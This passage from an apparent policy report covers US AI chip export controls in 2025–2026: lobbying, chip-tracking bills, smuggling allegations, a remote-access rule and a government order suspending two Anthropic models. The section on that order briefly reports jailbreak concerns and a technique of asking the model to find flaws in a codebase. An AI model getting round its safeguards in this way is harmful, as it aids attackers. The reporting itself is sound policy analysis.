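The company also worked through the Semiconductor Industry Association. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) reported on 1 December that the association had run a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million to keep the industry able to sell technology to China. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel and a longtime member of the association's board, helped direct it. CBS's sources said Teter spoke several times a day with government officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

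The $10.5 million is seven times the computer coalition's lobbying budget for 1999, without adjusting for inflation, but it is tiny compared with the possible sales. If Nvidia could sell China $50 billion of chips in a year and keep half of that as profit, the campaign would pay for itself by raising the chance of those sales by about 0.04 percentage points.

Access to the president was probably more important than money. Huang could take his case directly to Trump, which the computer makers' lobbyists of the 1990s could seldom do with Clinton. This worked while Trump could approve sales on his own authority, and in 2025 the White House helped to keep Congress from intervening. Access was less useful once Congress had put the controls into a defence bill that Trump wanted.

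AMD was less visible than Nvidia. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported in September that both companies were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions. The report comes from a small news site, but it fits AMD's interests and its membership of ITI. AMD could also leave most of the lobbying to Nvidia, since any licence policy that Nvidia won would cover AMD's equivalent chips.

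### What the two chip bills would do

The AI Overwatch Act would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress before licensing sales of advanced AI chips to China and other countries of concern, so that Congress had time to review them. Large arms sales already require similar notice, 15 or 30 days in advance, so the act would extend part of the arms export system to a product sold mostly to civilian data centres.

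The act also concerns Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips after the H100 and H200. In September Curi described an 18-month review period, down from two years in an earlier version, which ITI called "an eternity". The December text is apparently stricter. In *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026), Chris McGuire, who worked on the Biden administration's National Security Council, says it would ban Blackwell exports to China for the next 18 months.

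The ban would stop the president from offering Blackwell chips to Beijing in trade talks. It would not take away existing sales, because officials had already refused a licence for the B30, a Blackwell chip. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, is coming, and the Congressional Research Service expects that Nvidia may argue for selling Blackwell to China once it is no longer the company's best chip. Nvidia made its H20 and H200 sales the same way, by offering China chips that were behind its newest. An 18-month ban from December 2026 would block Blackwell sales to China until the middle of 2028.

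The Chip Security Act deals with smuggling. It would require a way to track the location of advanced chips, and exporters would have to tell the government if a chip had gone somewhere else or someone had tampered with it. Engineers have proposed a simple check that needs no satellite receiver. A server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. Because no signal can travel faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A chip that was supposed to be near a server in Singapore could not pass this test from Beijing, although the test would not give the chip's exact location.

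The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the tracking bill in March 2026 by 42 votes to 0. Industry groups argued that even the impression of more government control over American technology would drive customers away. A customer in Riyadh or Jakarta might well share this concern about trust. An objection that tracking would not work would be weaker, because Nvidia privately told Bill Foster, the Illinois Democrat behind the House bill, that it was technically possible, according to an *MIT Technology Review* story summarised by Newsroom America.

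Tracking would show where a chip is but not who is using it, so it would not detect a Chinese company renting time on a chip that stays in Malaysia.

### Megaspeed and the December hearings

In October 2026 the *New York Times* reported allegations about Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that bought Nvidia's chips. Megaspeed had reportedly supplied $7.5 billion of Blackwell chips to data centres in South-East Asia that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent used. American prosecutors were examining whether it had also helped smuggle Nvidia products into China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

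In October 2025, the New York Times reported that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's technology, was helping Chinese companies evade American export controls. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that its chips had been diverted.

Nvidia's conduct matters more for export policy. The company says it put Megaspeed on an internal block list in June 2025 and stopped selling to it directly. Trade data reportedly show that Nvidia products continued to reach firms linked to Megaspeed. In his opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee, Huang denied that Nvidia had knowingly sold advanced chips to companies that diverted them to China (CBS News, 2026). But he told the senators that he did believe smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang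 hearing*, 2026).

Senators of both parties criticised Jensen Huang at the Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, said the main questions were about Nvidia's profits and why the government had let the company put security at risk (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Some lawmakers accused Huang of lying about sales to China. The committee also authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

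The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) credits the hearing with increasing support for the bills. The order of events suggests a smaller effect. The Chip Security Act had passed its House committee unanimously seven months before the Megaspeed story, and all three bills were in the Senate's package by the summer. Scott approved their inclusion in the final defence bill before he opened the hearing, so Huang's testimony cannot explain his decision, although the scandal that led to the hearing might.

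The scandal's main effect was probably to make the bills harder to remove. Negotiators had dropped the Gain AI Act in 2025 with little public attention. Dropping the bills in December 2026 would have meant helping Nvidia in the week after senators accused its chief executive of endangering the country. As in the satellite scandal of 1998, a story about a company and China gave political force to the general benefit of a control, which usually lacks it. This time supporters of controls already had detailed bills ready, and two of the bills addressed the alleged offences more directly than the satellite law had.

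No recorded vote yet shows how many members changed their minds. A vote on the whole defence bill would not show this either, because members have many other reasons to support or oppose the bill.

### The defence bill on 9 December 2026

On 8 December Mike Rogers, the Alabama Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, released the final text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It is more than 4,000 pages long and includes all three chip bills, although McGuire said negotiators had softened the MATCH Act. As of 9 December, the House was preparing to vote within days, and The Business Times reported that Congress was on track to pass the controls.

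The House had passed its earlier version in July by 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines (Williams 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The vote was on $1.15 trillion of military spending, so it is weak evidence of how much support chip controls had.

Trump would find the defence bill hard to veto because he wants its military spending. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said in Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026) that the president would have to sign the bill with almost anything in it. The White House had given technical help with the Senate's versions of the chip bills, which suggests that it was bargaining over their wording rather than trying to block them.

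China's embassy had objected in July, when the Senate's plans became known. Its spokesman, Liu Chang, warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

The same defence bill would ban Chinese vehicles from the United States until at least 2042. General Motors and Toyota lobbied for the ban, which would protect them from Chinese competition in the US market, whereas the AI Overwatch Act would keep Nvidia out of China, where it hopes to sell.

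## Rented computing and access to AI models, 2025 and 2026

The chip bills of 2025 and 2026 cover chips that are physically shipped. A Chinese AI developer mostly wants computing power, which it can rent over the internet from a data centre in Malaysia. Someone abroad can also use an American AI model without receiving a copy of it. American export rules had long treated neither kind of remote access as an export, but in 2026 the government acted against both.

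### Why renting was legal

An export licence covers an item that passes from a seller to a buyer, but when a company rents out computing power, its chips stay where they are. The Bureau of Industry and Security advised in January 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was outside its rules, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The Bureau similarly held that no export occurred when foreigners used a program on an American server but could not download it.

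That left a gap in the controls on AI chips. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia needed a licence to buy them, but a Malaysian company could buy the same chips and rent them to the Chinese parent without one. Quartz (2026) reported that the bureau traced the subsidiary's licence requirement to 2023 and restated it in guidance in May 2026.

| What a Chinese company does | Licence needed before 19 November 2026 | Licence needed since |
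|---|---|---|
| Imports advanced AI chips | Yes | Yes |
| Buys them for a subsidiary abroad | Yes | Yes |
| Rents them in someone else's data centre abroad | No | Yes, above a threshold |
| Downloads openly published AI models | No | No |

The House had already passed a Remote Access Security Act to close the gap, by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The administration acted in November 2026, after the allegations about Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company.

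### The rule of 19 November 2026

The bureau announced the rule, which the Treasury and the National Security Council had written, on 16 November. The rule took effect three days later. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a policy researcher as saying they had never seen the bureau issue a rule it had not written.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to ship advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The same applies to companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those countries, such as a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba.

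A data centre's owner or operator needs a licence if the centre starts serving such customers after its chips have arrived. Data centres that were already serving them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. Officials will judge applications case by case.

"Significant" means a combined processing score above 12 million, the equivalent of about 760 H100s or H200s. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which had a combined score about 2.7 times that high. A company just below the threshold could still train such a model, but it would take nearly three times as long.

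Morrison Foerster explains that data centres count as one if they share work over a network. A Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites. Those chips would be of little use for training one large model, but they would be adequate for answering customers' questions, because each site can do that alone.

The rule also exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts. These systems can run on the same chips as a language model, so a data centre will somehow have to check what its customer is computing.

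The bureau calls the new control a "logical extension" of those on shipments. If China's access to a chip is dangerous because it could help to design weapons or plan cyberattacks, the danger is much the same whether the chip is in Shenzhen or Johor. Renting has one advantage for Washington over exporting, because a data centre can cut off a tenant but nobody can recall a chip from China. The same administration was also letting Chinese companies apply to import H200 chips outright.

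### What Chinese developers expect

Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed people cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is a worst case, because data centres can still apply for licences and small rentals remain exempt. Moonshot's rival Z.AI had hoped to release a new flagship model, GLM-5.5, by the end of 2026, but the rule could delay it until early 2027 or later.

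GLM-5.5 was already late when the rule took effect. Chinese developers rely partly on distillation, training a model on the answers of a more capable one, and OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at preventing it. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output. China wants this output partly to make up for the chips it cannot get. If Chinese models are delayed in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the delay is due to the rule and how much to the American companies' defences against distillation.

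Scarce computing power also encourages developers to use it more efficiently. Four days after the rule took effect, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). The company says the model performs as well as models with two to three trillion.

### Mild objections in South-East Asia

Data-centre operators in South-East Asia are the clearest losers. Malaysia attracted RM123.5 billion of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*), and some of the projects depend on Chinese demand. Yet within days Malaysia's government said that data centres must comply with US AI chip rules (CNA, 2026, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*).

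Singapore's response was nearly as restrained. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) quotes its ministries as saying they were "studying the details of this new measure carefully" and discussing "trusted access" for Singapore companies with Washington. They added that Singapore did not condone firms using their association with the country to get round other countries' laws. Singapore was itself investigating Megaspeed, so defending the rental trade would have been awkward.

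Both governments also had a lot to lose from a quarrel. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or further limits on chips. In the Siberian pipeline dispute of 1982, European governments could order their firms to ship equipment that those firms made, but Malaysia has no firm that it can order to make Nvidia chips.

American cloud companies had less reason to complain. They too need licences to supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers, but they are exempt from the separate licence requirement for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries. This gives them an advantage over local competitors. Garekar calls the likely result a "two-tier operating environment". Nvidia was badly placed to lead a campaign because Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive on 12 November, during the Megaspeed scandal.

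Lawyers raised more specific objections. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable", and data centres that relied on the opinions of 2009 and 2014 have good reason to dispute those statements. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, points out that the bureau issued the rule without first asking for comments. The bureau will accept comments until 19 January 2027, so organised opposition may still develop.

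### The control on model weights

A model's weights are the parameters that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model on their own machines, without the developer's permission or supervision. The worldwide chip licensing rule of January 2025 also covered the weights of closed models, which are models whose weights are not published by their developers, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*.

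The control applied to closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. An H100 can in theory perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If each chip achieved 40% of that, a company would need to run 100,000 H100s for about a month to reach the threshold.

Officials also worried that foreigners might train a model in an American data centre and take the weights home. A cloud company that helped them could be held partly responsible for an illegal export. Trade Compliance Resource Hub (2025) therefore advised providers to ask whether a customer planned to export its model and, if so, to apply for a licence.

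The exporters who fought the January rule cared mostly about chips. Developers of closed models had little interest in giving their weights to anyone, although they do copy them to their own data centres abroad to serve customers there. Officials dropped the control on weights together with the limits on chips. By the time the November 2026 rule deleted the entry for weights from the Commerce list, the government had found a quicker way to restrict a model.

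### The order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a government letter telling it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) explains that the two models have the same underlying capabilities, but Fable has more safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos went to selected organisations.

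The order took effect at once. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. An exporter of machines can check a shipping address, but an online service has only an account and a payment card, neither of which establishes citizenship.

The government did not publish the order. Its most likely basis, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, was a power in the 2018 export control law to inform a company privately that it needs a licence. The Commerce Department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking tools to particular Chinese buyers, but never to bar all foreigners from a product. The order was also hard to reconcile with the department's old position that using software on an American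 server is not an export. Anthropic complied, so no court had to decide the point.

The government feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" Fable, or get round the safeguards that stop it from helping with harmful tasks. Amazon researchers had found a way to make it identify software flaws, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that NSA reviewers had also raised concerns. The same list of flaws can help an engineer repair a program or an attacker break into it. If Fable could find serious flaws on request, each day of access added to the risk, and an export order was the government's fastest way to restrict access.

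Anthropic thought the evidence far too weak. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the technique as asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix any flaws. In a demonstration, the technique had found minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. British and American government testers, among others, had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a method that worked broadly. The company warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all releases of advanced models. It accepted, however, that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set by law.

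Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, and outsiders could not check the government's evidence because officials did not release it. But even if the danger was real, the order was an odd remedy. A jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal, and the order would have left Americans with full access. They lost access only because Anthropic could not separate its customers by nationality.

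Officials relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June they let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, which the Commerce Department called "certain trusted partners" in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the two models no longer needed an export licence, and access returned the next day.

In return, Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its future models before release. It also agreed to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Bove notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would have disliked the risk that the government might shut off its main product.

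### A licensing system in practice?

Ten days before the order, Trump had signed an executive order on voluntary testing of advanced models for their ability to attack computers. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* stresses that the text disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

Some observers thought the government was simply punishing Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after it refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. In *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, Transformer suspected that this feud mattered more than the jailbreak, and called the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system".

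OpenAI then confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. It said this should not become "the long-term default" (RANE, 2026). Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the OpenAI case as showing that Anthropic had not been singled out. Two think tanks with quite different politics agree that a de facto licensing system exists. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes an involuntary system of approval before release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* adds that officials reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" in August but would not publish it.

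The description is fair for the few most advanced models, though it rests heavily on two cases in one month. No law requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model at home. But a company that releases a model without the government's approval now knows it may have to withdraw the model the same evening. Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

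The restrictions on access to Fable work poorly as a licensing system. An ordinary application to the Commerce Department has deadlines and published criteria, but business customers who rely on Fable cannot tell when or why they might lose access again. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* presents the lack of a set process as the main lesson for these customers. Law firms had to advise clients on whether to start checking the nationality of people who use AI at work.

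Allies also object that the order treated British and Russian officials alike. British government experts had helped to test Fable, then lost access along with everybody else. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* connects the American system to "AI sovereignty", a country's ability to use advanced AI without depending on another government's consent. RANE warns that such limits could drive foreign customers to Chinese developers. Eighteen days was probably too short for many customers to switch, but a second order would make the warning more credible.

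### Closed models and open weights

Anthropic could obey within hours because it controlled access to the servers that ran its models. That control also made the order easy to reverse. Officials had only one company to bargain with, which badly wanted a settlement. Anthropic said it had hundreds of millions of users, but they were not organised, and the models were back before they had much reason to organise.

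Developers of closed models also favour some restrictions. They spend their own money on stopping distillation, because a Chinese company that trains on their models' answers may become a cheaper competitor. A US control that shuts out a Chinese buyer loses Nvidia a sale but may protect the sales of OpenAI and Anthropic. Closed-model developers object when a control cuts off paying customers outside China.

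Open weights are much harder to control. Once a developer has published them, anyone can copy them, and the developer has no list of who did. A letter ordering it to suspend foreign access would achieve nothing, just as no order could have retrieved the copies of the encryption program PGP that went abroad in 1991. The security case for controlling open weights is in one respect stronger than the case for controlling closed ones, because users can strip out a model's safeguards and nobody can switch the model off if a dangerous flaw comes to light.

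Officials would have to restrict model weights before publication, which would mean deciding what researchers may publish. American developers could argue, as Daniel Bernstein did about encryption code, that this is an unconstitutional prior restraint. Courts have not settled whether weights count as speech. The January 2025 control did not raise the question because it did not cover published weights.

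The opponents would be different too. Start-ups and universities build on published models, and so do researchers abroad who have no contract with the developer and could not ask it for access. They would share a cause with civil-liberties groups, as software firms did in the 1990s. They could also point to foreign availability, since the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.AI have published the weights of many of their models, and an American ban would leave foreign researchers using those.

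Washington cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing a model's weights, but it can make the model slower and more expensive to train, as the November rule tries to do. Controls on computing power do much less to stop people from using a trained model. At one byte per parameter, a 750-billion-parameter model takes up 750 gigabytes. Eight Nvidia H20 chips have a total of 768 gigabytes of memory, barely enough to hold it, and a combined processing score of about 19,000, less than 0.2% of the November threshold.
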